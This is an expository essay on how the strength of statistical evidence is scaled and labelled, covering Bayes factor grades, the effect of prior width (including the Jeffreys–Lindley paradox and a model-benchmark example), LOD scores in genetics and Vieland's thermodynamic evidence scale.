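Let *l* be the natural logarithm of the odds on a hypothesis and *p* its probability, so that *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ˡ). Evidence adds to *l*. The derivation has four steps:

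1. A small addition to *l* raises *p* at the rate *p*(1 − *p*). This rate measures the effect of evidence. It is greatest, at ¼, when *p* = ½.
2. As *l* increases, the rate itself changes by *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*p*). Above *p* = ½ this is negative, so further evidence has less and less effect.
3. The effect changes fastest where the next derivative, *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 6*p* + 6*p*²), is zero. Solving 6*p*² − 6*p* + 1 = 0 gives *p* = ½(1 ± 1/√3), or 0.211 and 0.789.
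4. A probability of 0.789 is odds of (√3 + 1)/(√3 − 1) = 2 + √3, or 3.73 to 1.

Dudbridge calls a probability between 0.5 and 0.789 a "weaker belief" and anything higher a "stronger belief". One unit of evidence is the smallest ratio that will turn any weaker belief into a stronger one. That ratio is 3.73, which is what a belief barely above one half needs. Units multiply, so two units are a ratio of 13.9, three are 52 and four are 194. Starting from even odds, two, three and four units lead to probabilities of 93.3%, 98.1% and 99.5%.

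With this scale, a researcher can report "two units" of evidence without needing an adjective to describe it. *Empirical Bayes factors for common hypothesis tests* (Dudbridge, 2023) presents the scale as an objective replacement for scales based on subjective experience.

The calculation is correct, but the unit depends on several choices. Dudbridge assumes that people reason with probabilities rather than odds. On a log-odds scale, equal weights of evidence always have equal effects, so there is no point where the effect starts to shrink. He also chose one of several possible criteria for where a large effect ends. His boundary is at a probability of 0.789, where evidence still has two thirds of its maximum effect. Putting the boundary where the effect has halved would give a probability of 0.854 and a unit of 5.83.

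The bend is also gradual, as Dudbridge acknowledges by calling his threshold soft. Starting from even odds, a ratio of 3 or 5 leads to a point where the effect is falling at a rate within 4% of its maximum. The mathematics therefore suggests a unit of roughly 3 to 5 and gives little reason to prefer 3.73 to 4. Such a unit is close to the width of one of Jeffreys's grades, but this doesn't show that he chose the right words for the grades.

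### Changes in use

Researchers who cite Jeffreys often use limits for the grades that someone else set. *bayesstats ic*, an entry in the manual for the statistics program Stata, credits him with the four-grade scale that Kass and Raftery made by merging two of his grades. A ratio of 50 is "strong" on that scale but "very strong" in Jeffreys's book. StatLect lists three widely cited versions of "Jeffreys' scale", in which "strong" evidence begins at 10 or 20 and ends at 30, 31.6 or 150.

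Two astrophysics papers from 2025 differ much more on what counts as strong evidence. *Multi-wavelength analysis of the progenitor of GRB 230307A via Bayesian model comparison* (Alfradique, da Mata and colleagues, 2025) compares explanations for an exceptionally bright gamma-ray burst. It cites Jeffreys's scale as its criterion, but calls evidence strong only when the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor is above 5, which means a Bayes factor above 148. *Bayesian Analysis of the Neutron Star EoS and Model Comparison* (Imam and Patra, 2025) compares five models of the matter inside neutron stars. On what it calls a common scale, evidence is strong once the natural logarithm is above 1, which means a Bayes factor above only 2.7.

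The two thresholds for "strong" differ by a factor of 55. Imam and Patra call a ratio of 3 strong evidence, Alfradique and colleagues call it weak, and Jeffreys calls it not worth more than a bare mention. At even prior odds between two models, a ratio of 3 leaves the less favoured one with a probability of 25%.

The choice of scale did not change the labels in the gamma-ray study, because every rival model was worse than the best one by more than 5 in natural logarithms. Alfradique and colleagues also checked how well each model predicted observations left out of the fit. One rival was only about two standard errors worse than the best model on this test, and they kept it as a possible alternative.

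The table places a ratio of 15 on all of these scales. It is 11.8 decibans and has a natural logarithm of 2.7.

| Scale | Position of a ratio of 15 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | between 10 and 31.6 | strong |
| Kass and Raftery | between 3 and 20 | positive |
| Goodman | between 10 and 20 | strong |
| Lee and Wagenmakers | between 10 and 30 | strong |
| Royall | 3.9 black balls | between "fairly strong" and "strong" |
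| Dudbridge | 2.1 units | none |
| Alfradique and colleagues | logarithm between 2 and 5 | moderate |
| Imam and Patra | logarithm above 1 | strong |

Goodman's label for a ratio of 15 depends on how one reads his scale. Dudbridge treats each reference point as the top of a range, so any ratio above 10 and up to 20 is "strong". If 10 and 20 are instead typical examples of "moderate" and "strong" evidence, 15 falls between the two. Dudbridge also treats Royall's reference points as the tops of ranges, which would make 15 "strong", although Royall reserved that word for five black balls.

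### How people judge the ratios

Nicebread's blog post *What does a Bayes factor feel like?* describes a class exercise that gives some informal evidence about how people judge Bayes factors. The teacher asks volunteers to find out whether a covered bag holds equal numbers of marbles of two colours. They may draw as many marbles as they like, but each costs them 10 cents. The true mixture is 2 to 1.

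The volunteers often stop while the Bayes factor is still in the "anecdotal" range, below 3, and some teams wrongly conclude that the colours are equal. The teacher also has the impression that such ratios can look conclusive. Two marbles of one colour and nine of the other, for example, give a Bayes factor of 2.7. The label "anecdotal" may understate how convincing such data look, or people may be too easily convinced. The exercise cannot separate these explanations, because it discouraged caution and the volunteers lost little by being wrong. Nicebread suggests that they might draw more marbles if the decision concerned a drug with severe side effects. The exercise also did not test how people interpret the labels.

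How data are presented also affects how strong the evidence looks. The blogger Nicebread plotted the heights of a sample of men and women as coloured lines. The Bayes factor in favour of a difference was 14.5, which is "strong" on Lee and Wagenmakers's scale, but Nicebread could not tell by eye whether the men were taller until the lines were sorted by height. How strong data look to a reader therefore seems an unreliable basis for setting the labels.

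### Arguments for and against labels

Labels make evidence easier to communicate, particularly to readers who have no feeling for a ratio of 3.7. They can also be about as precise as the analysis justifies. Dudbridge points out that researchers rarely state either the prior or the posterior odds precisely, so usually only the order of magnitude of the Bayes factor matters. Bayes factors for complex models can also be difficult to compute, and Kass and Raftery discuss a simple method that is unstable but often accurate enough to identify the right grade. When the estimate is that rough, reporting the grade may be more honest than reporting three digits.

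But in any set of grades, results on either side of a boundary can be almost identical. At even prior odds, a ratio of 2.9 gives the favoured hypothesis a probability of 74.4% and a ratio of 3.1 gives it 75.6%, yet on Lee and Wagenmakers's scale the first is "anecdotal" evidence and the second is "moderate". Nicebread fears that such boundaries could become as sacred as the 5% threshold for p-values.

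In a short test, a single answer can move the evidence past a whole grade. In the ten-item test of the earlier sections, scores of 5, 6 and 7 give ratios of 1, 16 and 256. Going from 5 to 6 takes the evidence from none to "strong" on Jeffreys's scale, and going from 6 to 7 takes it to "decisive". No score gives a ratio in his "substantial" or "very strong" grades.

*Using evidence to make decisions* (Jenkins, 2020) shows how widely the grade can vary between repetitions of one experiment. Jenkins simulated measurements of a spectral line, a narrow peak in the light from a source, and asked which of two similar curves described its shape. His first simulated dataset favoured the true curve by 335 to 1, although the two best fits looked almost the same. He repeated the simulation 1,000 times with new random noise. The average weight of evidence corresponded to odds of about 33 to 1, but individual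 results fell in every grade from "not worth more than a bare mention" to "decisive". The grade of a single result is therefore a poor guide to what another run of the same experiment would yield.

Jenkins also tested the grades as decision rules. A researcher who accepted a curve only on "decisive" evidence, a ratio above 100, would seldom be wrong to accept it but would miss a true curve more than 60% of the time. At even prior odds, this caution would be largely unnecessary, because accepting the curve whenever the ratio exceeded 1 would be right more than 90% of the time. The grades were more useful for distinguishing between results when the prior odds were 1 to 10 against the curve, and when the loss from a wrong acceptance was ten times the gain from a right one. He notes that betting a dollar and launching the D-Day landings call for very different standards of decisive evidence.

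A label doesn't tell readers the prior odds or how serious each kind of error would be, and it hides the ratio they would need to combine with them. It also doesn't show how much the ratio depends on a prior distribution within one of the hypotheses. Printing the ratio beside the label is easy and gives readers the missing number, though not its dependence on that prior distribution. It also protects the result from changes in language. Dudbridge observes that scales from the twentieth century predate the surge in large datasets, so evidence that seemed strong then may not seem strong now, whereas a ratio of 15 will still multiply the odds by 15.

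## How the width of a prior changes a Bayes factor

The prior distribution within a hypothesis can greatly change a Bayes factor when one hypothesis is exact and the other is vague. For example, when evaluators ask whether a model is only guessing, the guessing hypothesis implies a single accuracy, while the alternative allows almost any accuracy.

### A score of 532 out of 1,000

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 independent questions with two possible answers each. A model that guesses is right 50% of the time, so it should score about 500. The model being tested scores 532, which is about two standard deviations above 500 and gives a p-value just under 5%.

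A guessing model scores exactly 532 in 0.326% of tests. To find the corresponding figure for a model that isn't guessing, the evaluators average the likelihood over its possible accuracies. They might choose either of two priors:

- **Wide prior:** every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. All 1,001 possible scores then have the same probability, so a score of 532 has a probability of 1/1,001, or 0.0999%.
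- **Narrow prior:** every accuracy from 45% to 55% is equally plausible, and no other accuracy is possible. This range contributes 87.4% of the total in the previous average, and each accuracy in it now has ten times the weight. The probability of a score of 532 is 10 × 0.874 × 0.0999%, or 0.873%.

Dividing by the figure for guessing, or the other way round, gives the Bayes factors:

| Alternative to guessing | Calculation | Bayes factor |
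|---|---|---|
| Wide prior | 0.326 / 0.0999 | 3.3 to 1 for chance |
| Narrow prior | 0.873 / 0.326 | 2.7 to 1 against chance |

At even prior odds, the probability that the model is guessing is 77% with the wide prior and 27% with the narrow one. For ranges centred on 50%, the Bayes factor favours guessing only when the range is wider than about 35% to 65%.

The wide prior does badly because most of the accuracies it allows, such as 20% or 90%, would almost never produce a score of 532. They lower the average without affecting the estimate of the model's accuracy. If the model is not guessing, its expected accuracy after the test is 53.2% with the wide prior and 52.8% with the narrow one. Evaluators can therefore agree closely on the model's accuracy but disagree about whether the test favours guessing.

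### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

The wide prior does even worse on longer tests. Suppose the number of questions increases but the score always stays about two standard deviations above chance, so that the p-value hardly changes:

| Questions | Correct answers | Accuracy | Bayes factor for chance, wide prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 532 | 53.2% | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 5,101 | 51.0% | 10 |
| 100,000 | 50,320 | 50.3% | 33 |
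| 1,000,000 | 501,012 | 50.1% | 103 |

This is the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, named after Jeffreys and the statistician Dennis Lindley, who published it as a paradox in 1957. The coin tosses in the previous section were another instance. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, states it for the average of *n* normally distributed measurements. Let *t* be the distance between that average and the value under the exact hypothesis, in standard errors. If the prior for the true value is a normal distribution as wide as the spread of a single measurement, the Bayes factor for the exact hypothesis is:

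B = √(1 + *n*) × exp(−*n* *t*² / (2(1 + *n*)))

As *n* grows with *t* fixed, the exponential approaches exp(−*t*²/2), but the square root grows without limit. When *t* is 1.96, a significance test rejects the exact hypothesis at the 5% level, but with 16,818 measurements B is 19, so at even prior odds the exact hypothesis has a posterior probability of 95%.

The square root arises because a test with 100 times as many questions narrows the range of accuracies that fit the score to a tenth of its width, so the range contains a tenth as much of the prior. Chance accuracy is still two standard deviations from the score, so it fits about as well as before compared with the best-fitting accuracy.

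Despite the paradox, a long test can still give strong evidence that a model is better than chance. Robert points out that *t* would not stay fixed as data accumulated. If the model's true accuracy were 53.2%, it would score about 5,320 on 10,000 questions, which is more than six standard deviations above chance. Even with the wide prior, the Bayes factor would be about 10 million to 1 against guessing.

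The paradox rules out a fixed conversion between p-values and Bayes factors. With the wide prior, a Bayes factor of 1 requires a score 2.5 standard deviations above chance on 1,000 questions, and 3.7 standard deviations on a million. *A New Look at Bayesian Testing* (2026) attributes the paradox to this logarithmic growth of the threshold, not to a defect in either method. Wagenmakers and Ly (2022) report in *History and nature of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox* that Jeffreys repeatedly argued against rejecting an exact hypothesis at a constant multiple of the standard error.

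Under the same formula, the Bayes factor for the exact hypothesis also rises without limit as the prior becomes wider, for any fixed data. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) calls this Bartlett's paradox. In the benchmark, accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so a uniform prior centred on 50% can raise the factor for chance only to 3.3. The factor has no such limit when the quantity being measured has no natural bounds. Robert does not find the result paradoxical, because someone who is completely undecided about what the alternative says has no basis for choosing it.

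### The Bayes factor reversal theorem

Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, proves that a prior's width can reverse the direction of the evidence for a whole class of results. The theorem assumes *n* independent, normally distributed measurements with a known standard deviation of 1. The exact hypothesis is that their true mean is zero. Under the alternative, the true mean has a normal prior centred on zero with standard deviation τ. If the observed average is *z* standard errors from zero and *k* = *n*τ², the Bayes factor for the exact hypothesis is:

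B = √(1 + *k*) × exp(−*z*²*k* / (2(1 + *k*)))

The proof follows B as the prior widens:

1. When *k* = 0, both hypotheses say the mean is zero, so B = 1.
2. If *z* is greater than 1 in either direction, B at first falls below 1, which favours the alternative. It reaches its minimum at *k* = *z*² − 1.
3. From there B rises without limit, so it passes 1 exactly once more.

Lovric calls this crossing the flip point. It satisfies (1 + *k*) ln(1 + *k*) = *z*²*k*. The Bayes factor favours the alternative under any narrower prior and the exact hypothesis under any wider one. Every result that is significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test has a flip point, because its |*z*| is above 1.96.

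In Lovric's example, 50 measurements give a *z* of 2. The flip point, where the Bayes factor starts to favour the exact hypothesis over the alternative, is at a prior standard deviation of 0.99. A standard deviation of 0.8 gives odds of 1.2 to 1 for the alternative, and one of 1.5 gives odds of 1.5 to 1 for the exact hypothesis. The formula applies approximately to the score of 532, where it gives a flip point of 11.7 percentage points. No normal prior centred on 50% makes the evidence against chance stronger than 2.3 to 1.

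By the theorem, a wide enough prior can reverse the result, but it may be wider than anyone would hold. For 100 measurements and a *z* of 3, the flip point is a prior standard deviation of 9, which treats effects nine times the spread of individual measurements as unremarkable. In the benchmark, a score of 541 or more counts against chance with any uniform prior centred on 50%, because even the full range from 0% to 100% is too narrow to reverse it. Reversals mainly affect borderline results such as 532.

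Lovric presents the reversal as a new conflict within Bayesian inference, but *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"* (2010) notes that Bartlett's 1957 reply to Lindley already implied that two Bayesians could strongly disagree. Lovric adds an exact equation for where the reversal happens. He concludes that a Bayes factor does not summarize the data alone, although Kass and Raftery's description of it might suggest that it does.

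### Two priors ask two questions

A common reply is that the prior is part of the hypothesis. In the benchmark, the hypothesis with the wide prior is that the model's accuracy could be anything, and the one with the narrow prior is that it is within five points of chance. They predict different scores, so the evidence can favour one over guessing and not the other. The two Bayes factors are also consistent with each other. The score favours the narrow prior over guessing by 2.7 to 1 and guessing over the wide prior by 3.3 to 1, so it favours the narrow prior over the wide one by the product, about 8.7 to 1.

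Evaluators probably want to know whether the model does better than chance, but both priors give half their weight to accuracies below 50%. If the alternative includes only accuracies from 50% to 55%, the Bayes factor becomes 5.2 to 1 against guessing.

This reply removes the contradiction, but the evaluators still have to choose a question. Someone who chooses the prior after seeing the score can often get the answer they want, and that answer may not concern what readers care about. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) distinguishes evidence that an effect is exactly zero from evidence that it is too small to matter. The Bayes factor of 3.3 to 1 in favour of chance does not show that the model's advantage is negligible. To show that, the evaluators would have to say how small an advantage is negligible and test for it directly.

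### Default priors and sensitivity ranges

A default prior removes some of the choice because every study then tests the same alternative. Two widely used statistics programs, JASP and the BayesFactor package, measure effects in standard deviations and use a bell-shaped prior with heavy tails for the alternative. The default setting puts half of the prior probability on effects larger than 0.71 standard deviations. Lovric found that in his example of 50 measurements, this default gives a Bayes factor of almost exactly 1, while a slightly narrower prior favours one hypothesis and a slightly wider prior favours the other.

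A default prior also has to suit the quantity being measured. If a model guesses on two-choice questions, its score on a single question has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, so the same default would put 39% of its weight on accuracies below 0% or above 100%.

Another way to standardize a prior is to set its width as a fraction of the response scale. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, surveyed people before and after they read about AI. Some read passages that described AI systems in human terms, such as "how they think", and others read versions edited to avoid such language. The questions had scales of different lengths, so the researchers set the prior's standard deviation to one eighth of each scale's width, which is 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 and 0.125 for questions with two possible values. They chose one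 eighth to represent a small but meaningful effect, but they based this partly on the changes they had observed after each set of passages, so the rule was not independent of the data.

They then repeated the main comparisons with priors half as wide and one and a half times as wide. For passages about language models, they compared the effects of the two kinds of wording on thirteen outcomes. With the original prior, seven comparisons gave a factor above 3 in favour of no difference, which the researchers label "moderate" evidence. Only two did with the narrower prior, and ten did with the wider one. Hou and colleagues describe the results as generally consistent. That is fair for their overall conclusion, since no width produced even moderate evidence of a difference, but the width changed many of the labels. In one comparison for passages about recommendation systems, it also changed the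 direction of the evidence, from a factor of 1.09 in favour of a difference with the narrower prior to a factor of 1.55 against one with the original.

Even under their rule, the Bayes factor for the benchmark depends on where the scale is taken to start. One eighth of the scale from 0% to 100% is 12.5 points, and a normal prior with that standard deviation gives 1.06 to 1 in favour of chance. But the useful part of the scale arguably starts at 50%. One eighth of the range from 50% to 100% is 6.25 points, which gives 1.7 to 1 against chance.

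Reporting a range of results makes this dependence visible. A prior half as wide as 12.5 points gives a Bayes factor of 1.7 to 1 against chance, while a prior one and a half times as wide as 12.5 points gives 1.6 to 1 for chance. Readers can see from this range that the score is weak evidence either way. However, a range is only as informative as the set of priors behind it, so evaluators need to explain how they chose the narrowest and widest ones. Reporting Lovric's flip point as well helps readers judge whether a reasonable prior could lie on the other side of it.

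### A separate measure of strength

Evans and his co-authors argue instead that the Bayes factor gives only the direction of the evidence, and that its strength needs a second number. In *How to Measure Statistical Evidence and Its Strength* (Al-Labadi, Alzaatreh and Evans, 2023), they prefer to measure direction with the relative belief ratio, which is the probability of a hypothesis after the data divided by its probability before. A ratio above 1 is evidence for the hypothesis, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it. For a single value on a continuous scale, such as an accuracy of exactly 50%, they divide probability densities instead. In the benchmark, this ratio equals the Bayes factor for chance.

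Their measure of strength is the posterior probability that the true value has a relative belief ratio no higher than that of the value being tested. When the tested value's ratio is above 1, the evidence for the hypothesis is strong if this probability is near 1 and weak if it is near 0. When the ratio is below 1, a probability near 0 means strong evidence against the hypothesis.

With the wide prior, the density at 50% rises from 1 to 3.26, so the ratio is 3.26. But accuracies between 50% and about 56.4% have higher ratios, and the probability that the true accuracy is in that range is 95.7%. The strength is the remaining 4.3%. With the narrow prior, the density at 50% falls from 10 to 3.73, so the ratio is 0.37. Accuracies between 50% and 55% now have higher ratios, and the probability that the true accuracy is in that range is 97.5%.

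| Prior | Relative belief ratio | Strength | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 3.26 | 0.043 | weak evidence for chance |
| Narrow | 0.37 | 0.025 | strong evidence against chance |

The second number makes the disagreement less stark because it shows that the evidence for chance is weak under the wide prior, even though the ratio is in Jeffreys's "substantial" grade. Evans shows that as a normal prior becomes very wide, the strength approaches the p-value, so in the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox a small p-value always comes with weak evidence for the exact hypothesis. This link to the p-value will not reassure people who chose Bayes factors because they distrusted p-values.

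Measuring the strength of the evidence does not stop its direction from reversing, so Evans calculates, before anyone collects data, how often a prior would mislead. One error is failing to find evidence for chance when the model is guessing. The other is failing to find evidence against chance when the model is better than chance by a meaningful amount, here taken to be three percentage points.

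| Prior and test length | No evidence for chance from a guessing model | No evidence against chance from a 53% model |
|---|---|---|
| Wide, 1,000 questions | 1% | 75% |
| Narrow, 1,000 questions | 17% | 29% |
| Wide, 10,000 questions | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Narrow, 10,000 questions | 4% | below 0.01% |

Changing the prior makes one error less likely and the other more likely. Evans therefore recommends a prior just wide enough to cover the plausible values and a sample large enough to make both errors rare. On this benchmark, 1,000 questions are too few to detect a three-point advantage reliably with either prior.

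Another objection is that the relative belief ratio can seem incoherent. With the wide prior, a score of 532 is evidence that the accuracy is exactly 50%, yet it lowers the probability that the accuracy is 50% or less from 50% to about 2%. The score therefore supports a claim while counting heavily against a broader claim that includes it. Al-Labadi and colleagues reply that this is reasonable because evidence measures a change in belief. Most accuracies below 50% fit the score much worse than 50% itself does.

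Al-Labadi and colleagues also set no fixed threshold for calling the strength "strong", because they think it depends on the application. They argue that a 1 in 1,000 probability of guilt is far too low to convict someone, but that the same probability of carrying a highly infectious disease might justify a few days of quarantine. When there are only two possibilities, as in these examples, their measure of strength is the posterior probability, so readers who start with different prior odds will assign different strengths to the same result.

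Al-Labadi and colleagues conclude that there appears to be no universal scale of evidence, but they prove that their measure of strength can never exceed the relative belief ratio. By their standard, a ratio of 0.01 is therefore strong evidence against a hypothesis in any problem, although no ratio guarantees strong evidence in favour.

### What a shared label can mean

On Jeffreys's scale, a score of 532 is "substantial" evidence for chance with the wide prior and "not worth more than a bare mention" against it with the narrow one. The prior also determines which labels are possible. A score of 500, the best possible result for chance, gives a factor of 25 for chance with the wide prior, which is "strong" evidence. With the narrow prior the factor is only 2.5, so no score on this benchmark can be "substantial" evidence for chance under that prior.

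If two evaluations both report "substantial" evidence for chance, their results multiply the odds by similar amounts, but the odds may be between different pairs of hypotheses. The shared label does not show that the models performed similarly, or that either evaluation would have detected a small advantage. The labels are easier to compare when both evaluations use the same prior and the same number of questions, though another prior might still change how the two results rank. A label such as "substantial evidence for chance over an accuracy anywhere from 0% to 100%" is clumsy, but it identifies the alternative to which chance was compared.

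## Linkage scores in genetics and the search for an absolute zero of evidence

Most evidence scales leave the prior odds to the reader. In genetics, however, the traditional threshold for evidence that two genes lie close together, a LOD score of 3, comes from an explicit estimate of those odds. The statistical geneticist Veronica Vieland argues that LOD scores have no constant unit, and she and her colleagues have tried to build a scale that has one, modelled on temperature.

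### The LOD score

A parent has two copies of each chromosome and passes on a mixture of them, because the copies swap segments before an egg or sperm forms. These swaps often separate genes that are far apart on a chromosome but rarely separate genes that are close together. Geneticists call this separation recombination, and they call its probability the recombination fraction, θ. θ is near 0 for neighbouring genes and ½ for genes on different chromosomes. Two genes are linked if θ is below ½.

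Suppose geneticists can tell, for each of *n* children, whether recombination separated two genes, and find that it did in *x* of them. The LOD score is the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio for a given θ against ½:

LOD(θ) = log₁₀ [θˣ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˣ / (½)ⁿ]

If θ is 0, ten out of ten children are certain to show no recombination. If the genes are unlinked, the probability of that result is 1 in 1,024. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2¹⁰, and its base-10 logarithm, the LOD score, is 3.01. The unit is the ban, so a LOD score of 3 is 30 decibans. If one of the ten children shows recombination, θ cannot be 0, but it could be 0.1, which gives a score of 1.6. Scores from independent families can be added if they all use the same θ.

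### Morton's threshold

The threshold comes from Morton's *Sequential Tests for the Detection of Linkage* (1955). A single family is rarely enough to determine whether there is linkage, so Morton used Wald's sequential method, with an upper limit for accepting linkage and a lower one for rejecting the assumed θ. In three of Morton's four example tests, the limits were ratios of 1,000 and 1/100, which are scores of 3 and −2.

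He started from the prior probability that two randomly chosen genes are on the same chromosome, which he estimated from chromosome maps and counts as 34.5% in fruit flies, 11.7% in corn and 5.8% in mice. For humans, who have many chromosomes, he assumed 5%. He then required that fewer than 5% of reported linkages be false, because "a misleading linkage map is worse than no linkage map at all".

Let α be the probability that a test reports linkage between unlinked genes, and *P* the average probability that it detects a real linkage. Unlinked pairs are 19 times as common as linked ones, so the share of reported linkages that are false is:

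19α / (19α + *P*)

False linkages would make up 61% of those reported if the significance level (α) were 5%, the usual standard in statistics, and the power (*P*) were 60%. An upper limit of 1,000 on the likelihood ratio keeps α at about 0.1%, which reduces the false share to 3%. In Morton's three tests with this limit, the false share ranged from 2.6% to 4.6%, depending on the recombination fraction (θ) that each test assumed.

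Morton's threshold therefore combines biological data, a calculation and a decision about how many errors to tolerate. It suits one species and one kind of question. In humans, a score of 3 raises the odds from 1:19 to about 53:1. In fruit flies, a score of 2 would give the same final odds.

Later users often leave out the prior odds. *A recurrent F8 mutation (c.6046C>T) causing hemophilia A in 8% of northern Italian patients* (2015) explains a score of 3 as odds of 1,000 to 1 that the linkage did not arise by chance, which is true only if the prior odds are even. The threshold has also changed, because searching the whole genome makes a high score more likely to arise by chance. *Identification of Nuclear Genetic Loci Linked to Clinical Features of the m.3243A>G Mitochondrial DNA Variant* (2026) uses 3.3 for significant linkage and 1.86 for suggestive linkage.

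### One score, several error rates

Morton fixed θ before looking at the data. Geneticists now often report the highest score over all values of θ, and some methods let other quantities vary too. Teare and Barrett (2005) equate a maximum score of 3 with a p-value of 0.0001. That holds in large samples, but the ten-child result also scores 3, and it would occur in about one in 1,000 such families if the genes were unlinked.

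*On the choice of linkage statistics* (2007) compares three maximized LOD scores in data without linkage. A threshold of 2 produced a false positive somewhere in the genome 31% of the time with one statistic and almost 50% of the time with the other two. Keeping that rate at 5% required thresholds of 2.89, 3.23 and 3.19.

Different error rates do not prove that a likelihood ratio lacks a constant meaning, because a maximized ratio no longer compares two exact hypotheses. The maximum also tends to be higher when a method can adjust more quantities. But geneticists write all of these numbers as LOD scores, so a reader could easily assume they are interchangeable.

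Vieland (2011), in *Measurement of Evidence and Evidence of Measurement*, proposed treating evidence as a problem of measurement rather than of statistics. Vieland, Das and colleagues (2013), in *Measurement of statistical evidence on an absolute scale following thermodynamic principles*, then asked whether a rise in the log ratio from 1 to 2 means the same as a rise from 10 to 11. They thought nobody knew how to investigate the question.

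### Evidence as temperature

Physicists faced a similar difficulty with the degree before Kelvin, so Vieland's group borrowed the mathematics of heat. They began with a coin that is either fair or biased towards tails. Linkage analysis has the same form, with recombination in place of heads. For each probability of heads from 0 to ½, they calculated the likelihood ratio against a fair coin and drew the results as a curve. They then matched features of the curve to properties of a gas:

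| Gas | Coin tossing |
|---|---|
| temperature | evidence, *E* |
| volume | area under the curve, *V* |
| entropy | logarithm of the curve's highest value, *S* |
| heat | information from new data |

An equation of state links such properties of a gas. Vieland and Seok (2015), in *Statistical Evidence Measured on a Properly Calibrated Scale Across Nested and Non-nested Hypothesis Comparisons*, write the version for coins as:

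*S* = c₁ log *E* + c₂ log *V*

They set c₂ to 1, which gives:

*E* = (maximum likelihood ratio / *V*)^(1/c₁)

The argument for a constant unit comes from Kelvin's ideal heat engine, in which the ratio of heat taken in to heat given out depends only on the two temperatures. Vieland, Das and colleagues ran the same cycle with their equation and found that the ratio of information taken in to information given out depended only on the two values of *E*. Doubling *E* therefore corresponds to the same ratio anywhere on the scale.

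This follows from equations the group chose and from counterparts of the first two laws of thermodynamics, which they assumed. It makes the scale internally consistent. To argue that *E* measures evidence, they relied on intuitions about coin tosses. If the proportion of heads stays the same, evidence should grow with the number of tosses. As the proportion rises from 0 to ½, evidence of bias should shrink to a minimum, after which evidence of fairness should grow. New tosses should also add less evidence when there are already many. The group reports that *E* behaves in all these ways and that p-values, Bayes factors and maximum likelihood ratios do not.

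Science News' *Making Data Work* describes a workshop where other researchers welcomed the aim but doubted that it needed thermodynamics. They suggested that if the measure worked, its justification would not have to include the analogy. Vieland replied that she expected to find a deep mathematical connection.

### The unresolved constant

The original equation failed for a coin that might be biased in either direction. Vieland and Seok corrected it in 2015 by subtracting a quantity *b* from the area, which gave the equation the form of the van der Waals equation for real gases. They found *b* by "informed trial and error". *Statistical Evidence Measured on a Properly Calibrated Scale for Multinomial Hypothesis Comparisons* (Vieland and Seok, 2016) simplified *b* and extended the method to dice with any number of sides.

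For a three-sided die, many different sets of results mark the point where evidence of fairness becomes evidence of bias. *E* is almost the same for all of them, differing by less than 0.2% after 50 rolls, while the Bayes factor and the maximum likelihood ratio vary. Vieland and Seok take this as a sign that *E* is properly calibrated. But *E* stops behaving as they want when the hypotheses are not symmetrical around equal probabilities, and they accept that it is not yet general enough for most uses.

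The constant c₁ is a more basic problem. It corresponds to the heat capacity in the gas equation, and heat capacity differs between gases. The group first set c₁ to 1.5, the value for a gas of single atoms. In 2015 they tied it to the range of values that each hypothesis allows, with a baseline of 1 chosen "somewhat arbitrarily". This gave 1.5 for a coin that can be biased only towards tails and 2 for a coin that can be biased either way. They wrote that final validation of these values would have to come from the underlying theory.

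The choice matters because c₁ is an exponent. Getting 22 tails in a row is twice as much evidence of bias towards tails as getting 7 in a row if c₁ is 1.5, but 2.9 times as much if c₁ is 1. Until something other than convention fixes c₁, "twice as much evidence" has no definite meaning on this scale. The size of the degree is not fixed either, but that is harmless, as it is for temperature.

### Two situations that score zero

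Vieland's argument about zero does not depend on thermodynamics. In a 2018 draft of *Absolutely Zero Evidence*, Vieland considers a coin that lands heads with a probability of either ¼ or ¾. Rolling a die gives no information about the coin, so the log ratio between the two hypotheses is 0. The log ratio is also 0 if the coin is tossed and lands heads exactly half the time. However, more tosses with half heads would count increasingly against both hypotheses, while more rolls of the die would still reveal nothing about the coin.

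The same thing happens in the ten-item test, where a capable model passes each item with probability 0.8 and an incapable one with probability 0.2. Five passes in ten give a likelihood ratio of 1, and so do 500 in 1,000. But a capable model should pass about 800 of 1,000 items and an incapable one about 200, and 500 is almost 24 standard deviations from either. Evaluators would learn that both hypotheses are almost certainly wrong, but the weight of evidence between them would still be 0 bits.

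Vieland and Seok contrast a log ratio of 0 with absolute zero temperature. Different ways of approaching absolute zero, such as lowering the pressure or the entropy, all lead to the same physical state. But a log ratio of 0 can describe either a lack of relevant information or plenty of information that favours neither hypothesis.

The argument is less clear when one of the two hypotheses has to be true, as with "fair" and "not fair". The proportion of heads that gives a Bayes factor of 1 then moves closer to ½ as the tosses accumulate. No coin with a fixed probability of heads would keep matching this changing proportion, so data that kept the Bayes factor at 1 would cast doubt on the assumption that the probability is fixed. The draft counts this as growing evidence, but the 2023 version calls it debatable whether such information should count as evidence about the hypotheses at all.

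*Single-nucleotide polymorphism versus microsatellite markers in a combined linkage and segregation analysis* (2005) divides the posterior probability of linkage by its prior probability to get a score. A score of 1, the neutral point, can result from an absence of data or from a large, perfectly balanced dataset. Researchers sometimes describe the neutral point as if it had only one cause, and this paper interprets a score of 1 as data with no information for or against linkage.

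### The maximum divided by the average

Vieland and Seok's alternative statistic is the maximum likelihood ratio divided by the average likelihood ratio. For the coin that may be biased towards tails, the average covers all probabilities of heads from 0 to ½. Apart from a factor of 2, this is *E* with c₁ set to 1. The statistic has its minimum at the balance point, and data on either side of that point support different hypotheses. Unlike the log ratio, the minimum rises as the data accumulate:

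| Tosses | Value at the balance point |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 12.7 |

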